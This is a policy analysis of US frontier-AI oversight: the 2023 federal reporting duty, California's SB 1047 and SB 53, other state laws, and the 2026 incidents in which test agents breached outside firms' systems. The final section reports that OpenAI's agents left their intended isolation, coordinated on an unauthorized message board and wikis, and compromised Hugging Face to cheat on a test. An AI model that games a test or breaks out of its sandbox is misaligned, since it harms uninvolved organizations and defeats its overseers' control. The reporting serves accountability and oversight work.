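The government made some reporting compulsory before the institute signed its first voluntary agreement. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring information from developers of the most powerful models. This was the first federal duty to report AI safety tests. It needed no new statute because section 4.2 of the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president make sure American industry can supply the country's defense. The Act allows the government to demand reports from companies and to study whole industries.

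### What companies had to report

The duty applied to anyone developing or showing an intent to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) defines this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is, or could easily become, very good at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks or evading human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

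Developers had to describe their training plans and how they protected the training process from attack. They also had to say who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they guarded them. They had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful, and what they had done in response. Until NIST wrote guidance on such testing, the reports had to include any tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. This interim rule covered testing "that the company has conducted", so a company that had not tested for one of these risks apparently had no results to report on it.

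Officials cannot easily tell in advance whether a model will be dangerous, so the order relied on the amount of computation used to train it. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second had to report the clusters' location and total capacity. At full speed, such a cluster would need about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

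The order gives no reason for choosing 10^26, but the number was clearly meant for the next generation of models. Outside estimates put the computation used to train GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, at about a fifth of that. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues for such thresholds in general on the grounds that a developer can estimate computation before training starts and others can verify it afterwards. But a fixed number goes out of date, so the order told the department to update it regularly.

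### The proposed rule

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making the duty a standing regulation. Under the notice in the Federal Register (2024), a company would email the bureau every quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The bureau would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to correct an incomplete reply and seven to clarify one. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm this for seven more quarters.

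The proposed rule kept the 10^26 figure but changed the wording in a way that would have helped start-ups. The order covered any model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, which could include a small firm's modified version of a giant model. The proposed rule counted the operations in a training run, so a start-up that spent a few thousand dollars adapting someone else's model would have had nothing to report.

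The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It certified that the rule would not significantly affect a substantial number of small businesses, which in this industry meant firms with at most $47 million in revenue. It put the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents combined.

Divided among 15 companies, 5,000 hours comes to 333 hours each, or about two months of one person's time. At $300 an hour, a fairly generous average for engineers and lawyers, the cost would be $100,000 per company and $1.5 million for the industry. The 333 hours is the minimum for each company, because it assumes the largest possible number of companies. If only five had to report, each would spend 1,000 hours and $300,000. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) mistakenly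 treats 333 hours as the bureau's maximum for each company.

The trade associations thought even the total was far too low. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and internet companies, wrote that the bureau "vastly underestimates" the work. The Chamber said its members would need to involve the people who run their computers, build and test their models, forecast customer demand and give legal advice. This is plausible, and some companies knew what the questions were like because they had already answered an earlier survey. But none of the associations gave its own estimate. Increasing the figure tenfold, to about $1 million per company, is probably a reasonable way to allow for their objection, though it still leaves out the cost of the safety tests themselves.

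### What a training run costs

A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, that run would cost about $139 million. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated $69 million at the same hourly price in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024). His figure is lower because he assumed that developers would train with less precise 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's speed. He then added 50% for bugs and failed attempts, which brought his estimate to $104 million.

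The assumed price of a chip-hour is less out of date than the assumed chip speed. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)*, a forum post, puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI computing at about $9 billion to $11 billion a year. If a gigawatt runs half a million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each costs about $2.30 an hour. A Blackwell chip can perform roughly 10^15 useful operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so the same run now needs only 28 million chip-hours and costs about $63 million. That figure uses late-2025 costs and would apply to a developer with a large long-term contract. A developer paying $4 an hour in 2026 would spend $111 million.

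A fall from $139 million to $63 million in about two years is roughly a third a year. The table assumes a slightly slower fall of 30% a year from 2023 and compares the price of one run with the cost of a year of reporting.

| Cost of a 10^26 run | Reporting at $100,000 a year | Reporting at $1 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| $139 million (assumptions of 2023) | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| $63 million (costs of late 2025) | 0.16% | 1.6% |
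| $23 million (projected for 2028) | 0.4% | 4% |
| $4 million (projected for 2033) | 2.5% | 25% |

In the order's first years, reporting would have cost very little compared with training, even if the bureau's estimate was ten times too low. By 2033, a firm that met the federal definition of a small business might be able to afford a training run above the threshold, and at the higher estimate, reporting would add a quarter to the cost of that run. Critics who worried about future costs therefore had a better argument than those who worried about costs in 2024. Their argument also applies to later bills in California and Congress, which use the same threshold.

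Raising the threshold as computing gets cheaper would keep small firms out of the rule, but it could also let dangerous models go unreported. Training methods also improve, so a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2033 will probably be much more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2023. If the rule is meant to find dangerous models, there is an argument for keeping the threshold fixed and shortening the report for small firms.

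### The objections and the replies

The most basic objection was that the president had no authority to require the reports. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market group, called the order a misuse of emergency powers and asked the bureau to withdraw the rule. The bureau had already defended the rule in its notice. It said that makers of military aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already use AI, so the government needs to know which American companies can build the best models, whether those models are reliable and secure enough for defense work, and what an enemy could do with them.

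This reasoning seems strong for an occasional survey, since the Act expressly permits studies of industry's ability to support national defense. It is weaker as a basis for permanent quarterly reports on the safety of commercial products. The Center for AI Policy supported the rule, but its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) urged Congress to give the reports a firmer legal basis by authorizing them explicitly. Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the question.

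Trade secrets were a more practical worry. A report describing an unreleased model and the defenses around its weights would be very useful to a competitor or a foreign spy, and the bureau proposed to receive notifications by ordinary email. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, pointed out that encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately does little good if someone has broken into the inbox. The Act already forbade the government to disclose the information unless the president found that secrecy harmed national defense, but the associations also wanted an explicit exemption from public records requests. The Center for AI Policy also recommended an encrypted file-sharing system, so the two sides agreed on a remedy that the bureau could easily have adopted.

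SIIA warned that quarterly reporting might burden "emerging start-ups", but it did not explain how a start-up would spend about $100 million on a single training run. The bureau accepted that more companies would cross the threshold over time, and said future updates "may" limit the number. That is a weak assurance for a small firm planning several years ahead. A rule that automatically raised the threshold or explicitly exempted small businesses would have answered the objection better.

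Some supporters thought the rule required too little. Hamza Chaudhry (2024) wrote *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. He wanted fuller quarterly reports, a confidential channel for workers at AI companies and a registry of large collections of chips. The channel for workers would have helped with a weakness of self-reporting, since the company decides what to test and writes up the results.

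The comments also bear on the theory that big companies want regulation to hurt small ones. CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber all asked for less frequent reports, which is an odd request from anyone hoping to raise rivals' costs. But they did not ask the bureau to drop the rule, and they wanted influence over its details. CCIA wanted the bureau to write its questions in close consultation with industry, "especially with persons likely to exceed the technical thresholds". Both CCIA and SIIA recommended the method for counting operations proposed by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. Companies do need a common method, but whoever defines it partly decides which companies the rule covers.

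### What the government received

The bureau did collect some information through a compulsory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Three days later, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) announced that the government had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results". The law firm Wilson Sonsini's note on the proposed rule, *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, reports that major developers and computing providers had answered by September 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) more modestly calls the exercise a "pilot survey".

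The answers are confidential, so the public cannot judge how useful they were. They may have contained few test results for models above the threshold, because the bureau wrote in its September notice that 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". A company without a finished model of that size could report its plans, security and computing clusters, but had no such model to test. The survey may also have covered smaller models. SIIA's suggestions for improving it mention questions about benchmark scores, outside evaluators and when a company would pause development, which would apply to those models too.

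The threshold was still missing important models after the order was revoked. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick, whom Simon Willison quotes on his blog, that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025 fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The model was one of the best available at the time. In its early years, then, the threshold left out a leading company's main product, whereas critics had feared it would cover too many models.

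### The revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months. The proposed rule had not become final by mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and the revocation removed the instruction it was based on. Three days after the revocation, a second order directed agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

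Trump called the reporting requirement overly burdensome, according to CIO Dive. That is hard to reconcile with a cost of perhaps $1.5 million a year for the whole industry, or $15 million if the trade associations were right and the true cost was ten times higher. A president could also object to the requirement because he doubted its legal basis or believed it would lead to stricter rules. Whatever his reasons, he could end it without a hearing or evidence about costs because Congress had never voted for it.

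The Defense Production Act was still in force after the order ended, so the department could in principle have sent companies another survey the next day. But Kendler (2024), the Commerce official who signed the proposed rule, told senators in *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that the department's authority to study industry under the Act would expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed it. The reporting duty therefore depended on a president who wanted it and on a temporary law written for other purposes.

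A statute would have been harder to undo, because repeal needs both chambers of Congress, but it would have taken far longer to pass. The order produced a compulsory survey in under three months. This speed is useful in an emergency, but it makes planning difficult for companies, which may set up a reporting process for one president and dismantle it under the next. In June 2026, after the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House, the Trump administration changed its mind about reviewing frontier models. By then it had no reporting duty to build on, and it asked developers to cooperate voluntarily.

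## California's frontier AI bills and the start-up objection

California has gone further than Congress in regulating frontier models. Two bills by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, can be used to test the claim that large developers want safety rules because the rules hurt their rivals. The first, SB 1047, would have required developers to test their models and could have made them pay for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed the second, SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

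### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

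SB 1047 would have covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The cost condition would have protected small firms as computing prices fell, and the 2023 federal reporting duty had no such condition. Training with 10^26 operations costs about $111 million at 2026 market prices, so the bill's two conditions nearly coincide. If prices fell by 30% a year, a developer in 2033 could use about eleven times that much computation before the bill applied.

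Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol with a testing procedure. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill would have banned release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, but left that judgment to the developer, without requiring an official's approval.

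From 2026, developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The state attorney general could have sued for damages. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model with a computing cost of $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

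### How a rule for large developers could hurt start-ups

The investors' best argument was that SB 1047 would hurt start-ups indirectly, since hardly any could afford a $100 million training run and so have to obey the bill themselves. Many start-ups build products on open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. The bill would have required the original developer to take reasonable care over copies as well as the original. Critics objected that a company has little or no control over a model after someone else downloads it, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. They feared that companies such as Meta would stop releasing open models because of the liability. Start-ups would then have to rent closed models from a few large suppliers. Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, told Bloomberg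 Law that the bill might protect Big Tech.

Y Combinator, which funds and trains new companies, organized a letter that about 140 AI start-ups reportedly signed. The letter, as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*, warned that liability for unforeseen misuse could discourage investment and that developers could go to jail for failing to predict it. It also objected to the "kill switch", because developers cannot switch off a model running on someone else's computer. In a letter to Wiener, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz called the threshold arbitrary and complained that it could change (a16z, 2024). *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* also calls the bill's requirements unclear.

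The text supports another version of the objection. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could compare the developer's safety protocol with those used for similarly powerful models. The largest laboratories would have written most of those protocols. A challenger with a cheaper method might have had to prove in court that the method was just as safe, and its investors would have had to price in that risk.

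The open-model argument also had some support from officials who favored the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) doubted whether an original developer could guarantee a model's safety after extensive modification by others. OpenAI had stated that its models' behavior began to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (pieces of text). A leaked description put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. Very little additional training might therefore undo a developer's safeguards.

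But start-ups would not have lost the open models they were already using. The committee estimated that the most advanced models of the time used about a tenth of the computation needed for the bill to cover them. The danger was that start-ups would not get the next generation of open models, which depended on what Meta and other developers would have done. A developer might have kept releasing open models and accepted the legal risk, or it might have stopped releasing them for commercial reasons even without the bill.

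### Replies and amendments

Wiener answered the investors in a public letter accusing them of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements" (Fortune, 2024). He denied that the bill would imprison developers for failing to anticipate harm or effectively ban open releases. He also rejected the warning that companies would leave California, because moving would not exempt them. The bill's supporters often replied that it covered very few developers, which is true but does not address the argument about open models.

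The amendments addressed more of the start-up objection. In June 2024 the Assembly committee limited the "kill switch" requirement to models and copies that the developer controls, which removed the main problem with it. The June draft had required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, but the final text required reasonable care, a standard a developer can meet even if something later goes wrong. The final text also called for a yearly statement signed by a senior officer and didn't mention perjury.

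The objection to shifting thresholds was partly right. Under the June draft, a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, could have changed both computing thresholds from 2027. It could not have changed the $100 million test for new models, but fine-tuned models had no dollar test, so the office could have lowered their computing threshold until it covered start-ups. The final text added the $10 million minimum, and the legislature removed the division, as Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California's AI Safety Bill* reported. Another state agency could still change the computing thresholds, but not to cover a firm that spent less than $10 million.

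The final text also dropped a requirement that, from 2028, an accredited auditor certify a developer's compliance before release. In exchange, ordinary annual audits would have begun in 2026. This was probably a good trade for small firms, because waiting for a certificate does the most harm to a company with one product.

Read literally, the final wording on modified copies left out those that someone had fine-tuned for less than $10 million. This would have relieved the original developer of much of the responsibility critics feared. The sponsors may not have intended that result, and a court might have read the wording differently.

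The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, made a different argument about entrenchment, telling the committee that the bill favored existing large models and anything built on them over entirely new ones. That argument is less persuasive, because a new developer could spend up to $100 million on training before the bill applied.

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he objected that it covered only the largest models, though smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. He also worried about innovation, but protecting start-ups was not his main reason for the veto, and a bill that met his first objection would have covered more small firms.

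### Who supported and opposed the bills

Google and Meta objected to SB 1047 in letters to Wiener. Anthropic asked for changes, then told Newsom in August 2024 that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, wrote on X that California should probably pass the bill. The table's SB 53 positions are those listed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), dated 11 September 2025.

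| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | No registered position |
| Google | Opposed | No registered position |
| Meta | Opposed | No registered position |
| Anthropic | Cautiously favorable after amendments | Supported |
| xAI | Its owner favored passage | No registered position |
| Investors | a16z and Y Combinator opposed; Mythos Ventures and Lionheart Ventures supported | Neither a16z nor Y Combinator registered a position |
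| Start-ups | About 140 signed the Y Combinator letter; a smaller group, including Elicit and Depict.ai, supported | Elicit and Depict.ai supported |
| Trade associations | California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed | Chamber of Progress opposed; the other three opposed unless amended |

Most of the largest developers opposed SB 1047, though they should have welcomed it if they had expected it to hurt their rivals more than themselves. OpenAI's opposition is the hardest to explain with the capture theory, because OpenAI sold access to closed models and would have gained customers if Meta had stopped giving models away. Musk's support doesn't fit the theory well either, since xAI was a challenger in 2024.

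Still, lobbying positions don't always show what companies expect to gain. A company may misjudge a bill, or oppose it to win amendments and then accept the result. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it preferred federal regulation. Wiener replied that the company had not criticized a single provision of his bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI may have sincerely wanted one national rule, or it may have expected a federal rule to be weaker or easier to influence. Its letter is consistent with both explanations, but it is hard to reconcile with a plan to use this bill against start-ups.

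Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits the capture theory better. Its letter to the committee said that the requirements would formalize practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed, and that without the law, competition might push laboratories to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. Supporting a rule that costs a company little and prevents its rivals from saving money could be a way to raise rivals' costs. But the rivals were other large laboratories, and Anthropic praised the bill's exemptions for smaller companies. A company that sincerely feared a race to cut safety spending would have written much the same letter.

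The trade associations come closest to confirming the critics' suspicion. In 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition, expressed concern about SB 1047's effect on start-ups. A year later the Chamber, CCIA and TechNet complained in a letter that SB 53 focused on large developers "to the exclusion of other developers" whose models could be dangerous. They wanted the law to consider a model's risk instead of its developer's size. Google and Meta belong to CCIA, so the complaint looks like large companies asking the state to regulate their small competitors. It may also have been a tactic to weaken or defeat the bill, because the same letter asked for milder penalties and a 60-day period to correct violations.

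Lawmakers kept the size test but raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which spared medium-sized challengers. To satisfy opponents, they also removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. These last two changes mainly helped the large developers, but they did so by weakening the rules, not by putting start-ups at a disadvantage.

### SB 53's lighter approach

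SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties fall on developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year. When they release a model, they must summarize their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. They must also report to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months, with a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

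The law lets each company define its own risk thresholds and precautions rather than setting a level of safety that models must reach. The state can penalize a large developer for not following the ones it wrote. A small safety-minded company can therefore use a cheaper method than its rivals, but every company also has a reason to write a vague plan, since a vague promise is harder to break.

A smaller frontier developer has much less to do. Its report on a new model only has to include the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A company that has just spent roughly $100 million on a training run could probably write this in a few hours. Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious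 injury, and must not retaliate against whistleblowers. The committee describes the $1 million penalty as applying to large developers.

SB 53 also removed the basis for the best argument against SB 1047. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* points out that SB 53 does not make developers liable for downstream harm. Meta and other developers therefore have much less reason to stop releasing open models. The trade associations still wanted the text to state that a developer's duties end when an unaffiliated company substantially modifies its model, which would have been a sensible clarification.

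Both bills also included plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which Senator Scott Wiener's office promoted as infrastructure for start-ups and researchers. The cluster might help small firms more than any exemption, but under SB 53 even the planning depends on a separate appropriation.

SB 53's first year has produced little official evidence on costs or enforcement. The first annual reports on incidents and whistleblowers, due from 1 January 2027, will contain only anonymous totals and won't show what companies spent. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, even $3 million a year in compliance costs would be 0.6% of revenue, so SB 53 is unlikely to determine which companies survive. The start-up objection would be considerably stronger if there were evidence that several developers had held back open models or avoided training above 10^26 operations because of the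 law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. Like SB 53, it requires a safety plan and incident reports, but it gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

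Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. California removed its audit requirement from SB 53, but an earlier version of the bill would have started audits in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. With a 2028 start, auditors may be scarce and expensive, and the largest developers could reserve the best ones first. Second-tier laboratories would be most exposed to that problem because they are large enough to need an audit but less attractive as clients.

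Each additional state law also brings its own forms and deadlines, which a company with a large legal department can handle more easily. SB 53 reduces this burden a little by letting the state accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reports. Congress may override the state laws entirely.

### Regulating models or companies

These disputes over thresholds raise the question of what should bring a developer under a law. SB 1047 based coverage only on the model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that lawmakers should base it on the company instead.

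They think training computation is becoming a poor measure of danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Such models improve when they get more computing time to answer a question, which a training threshold does not count.

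Training computation is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the work of generating artificial training data, or a failed run that the developer had to restart. Two states could answer differently and cover different models under the same threshold. A company could also arrange its training to stay just below the threshold, and regulators would have to inspect its methods to find out.

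Some risks do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal an important algorithm, or an employee might sabotage a laboratory's safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. The paper compares AI companies to banks, whose products change quickly and whose safety depends on how the whole firm operates. Drugs change much less after they leave the factory, so regulators can reasonably judge them one at a time.

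Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, for example, covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Officials can track spending more easily than training techniques, and a high enough threshold exempts start-ups. They count only five to ten American firms at the frontier.

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group, co-led by Fei-Fei Li, to advise on a new bill. The group cautioned against thresholds based on the developer because small companies can build influential and risky models, and it gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. It worried that such thresholds would also cover large companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

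DeepSeek is a weaker example than it seems. The company reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token puts the training run at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold. SB 53 would therefore not have covered V3 even without the law's revenue test.

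The table applies three of the rules to invented companies. It assumes 2026 prices and counts only SB 53's heavier duties.

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53, heavier duties | $1 billion spending rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up that fine-tunes an open model for $50,000 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Developer with $100 million in revenue and a dangerous model trained with 10^25 operations | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
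| Bank with $20 billion in revenue that trains small models | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Laboratory with no revenue that spends $1.5 billion a year and trains with 2 × 10^26 operations | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Established laboratory with $10 billion in revenue and several models above 10^26 operations | Covered | Covered | Covered |

None of the rules covers the second company, whose model is dangerous but cheap. A law could apply directly to models with dangerous abilities, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that developers would then have a reason not to look for them. Government testing could reduce that problem if testers could access models from small developers as well as large ones.

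SB 53's heavier duties apply only to companies that both train a very large model and have high revenue, which avoids the working group's concern about other industries. The law's clearest mistake is to exempt well-funded laboratories with no sales from those duties. Lawmakers could correct this by applying the duties to frontier developers with either $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in annual AI spending. Some of the newly covered companies might call themselves start-ups, but with that much spending they can afford to publish a safety plan.

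## The 2026 AI agent breaches and the case for federal oversight

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organizations' computer systems. An agent is a model that works through a long task on a computer with little supervision. Supporters of federal oversight had argued for years that companies could not manage such risks alone, and they saw the breaches as confirmation. The breaches strengthen their case, but they support some parts far better than others. They also count against relying only on checks before release.

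### The argument and its advocates

The case for federal oversight has four premises. A dangerous model can hurt people who neither built it nor bought it, so its developer doesn't bear all the harm from an accident. The developer knows much more about the model than the public does. A company that slows down to be careful loses ground to rivals that don't. And some tests, such as whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent, need classified knowledge. If all this is true, companies left to themselves will take too many risks, outsiders won't notice in time, and a federal body is the natural choice to test the models.

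The first three premises would support oversight by California just as well. Only the fourth is an argument for federal oversight in particular, though a single national rule may have other advantages.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for oversight. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly and go undetected, that developers cannot reliably control a model once people are using it, and that models spread quickly through open release, imitation or theft. It concluded that self-regulation would probably be insufficient and called for safety standards, reporting to the government and some means of enforcement. It also considered licenses for the riskiest work.

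Several of the 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so the paper is unlikely to reassure people worried about regulatory capture. But it concedes much of the start-up objection. It says that regulation can increase the power of incumbents, that licensing should not overburden new entrants, and that the government could subsidize small developers' compliance costs.

The argument now has supporters in both parties. Maria Cantwell called on the Senate floor for strong federal standards with independent testing, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, thinks the administration's informal testing is good but wants to "firm it up". Lori Trahan wrote after Anthropic's disclosure that "we can't run AI safety on the honor system", and Jay Obernolte said the Hugging Face breach showed how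 urgent CAISI's mission is, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. Outside Congress, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers. Its policy director, Nat Purser, said oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

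### How the breaches came to light

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, discovered the largest breach itself in mid-July. It removed the intruder and told the public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not yet know whose agents were responsible.

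Three days later, a security alert at OpenAI led the company to its own agents. On 20 July it connected them to the attack, and it said so publicly the next day. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already canceled them.

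OpenAI had been testing the agents' skill at cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI intended them to work separately and without internet access. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face in an attempt to cheat on the test.

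Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs before the breach and failed to act on them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw agents using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet in late May, about six weeks before the breach. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the damaged system and testing resumed, but the people leading that response did not know about the message board.

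OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. The search began on 23 July and by the next day had found three breaches, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the breaches to a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, that left internet access open when both companies thought it was closed. Anthropic tried to notify the three victims on 27 July and disclosed the breaches publicly on 30 July. It reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

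The search also missed a fourth breach, dating from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for an outside review by METR. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, after searching 481 million records without finding a fifth, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

According to Fortune (2026), The Information first reported Meta's breach and Meta then confirmed it. Fortune also says that Irregular had again left internet access open by mistake. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement brief and vague, and the company did not name the victim. According to Willison (2026), Google knew in July about three breaches of its own but disclosed them only in September, when the Wall Street Journal asked. Google said it had seen no need to disclose them because its model did no harm and stopped each time it detected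 that it had entered a real company's systems.

| Breach | Who found it | Time until the public knew | Government involved beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI later traced it to its agents | 5 days for the attack, 10 for OpenAI's part in it | Hugging Face told law enforcement |
| Anthropic, first three | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | None in Anthropic's account |
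| Anthropic, fourth | Anthropic, while preparing records for METR | 7 to 8 months | Unclear |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear; Meta confirmed it in early August | Unclear |
| Google, three | Unclear | At least 7 weeks after Google knew | Unclear |

The best-documented cases therefore show very little government involvement. OpenAI investigated with the security company CrowdStrike and asked two private research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study its agents' behavior. Congress got involved later, in September, when Hawley's subcommittee opened an inquiry. Hawley complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. Reuters had found that OpenAI's agents also used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites to communicate.

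### Testing the four premises

The breaches strongly support the premise about outsiders. None of the victims had agreed to take part in a test, and in one of Anthropic's cases the model reached several hundred rows of a real organization's data. Lawsuits could make developers pay for such harm, and a legal advocacy group has already sued OpenAI in California. But Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told Liu to expect "a lot of confusing case law", and a victim that hasn't noticed an intrusion cannot sue. A duty to notify victims would probably help small companies most, because they are least likely to have security staff who would notice.

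Developers had the records of these breaches but did not always know what the records showed. OpenAI did not understand its records for about a week after the attack, and Anthropic did not look at some of its own for months. Google's silence fits better with the premise that developers knew about the breaches. This difference affects the remedy, because a duty to disclose does nothing about a breach the company hasn't found and could even give a careless company a reason not to look.

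The outside reviews also depended on the companies. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the warnings in May, which matter most for judging whether OpenAI could have prevented it. A government investigator could have set its own dates and examined those warnings too.
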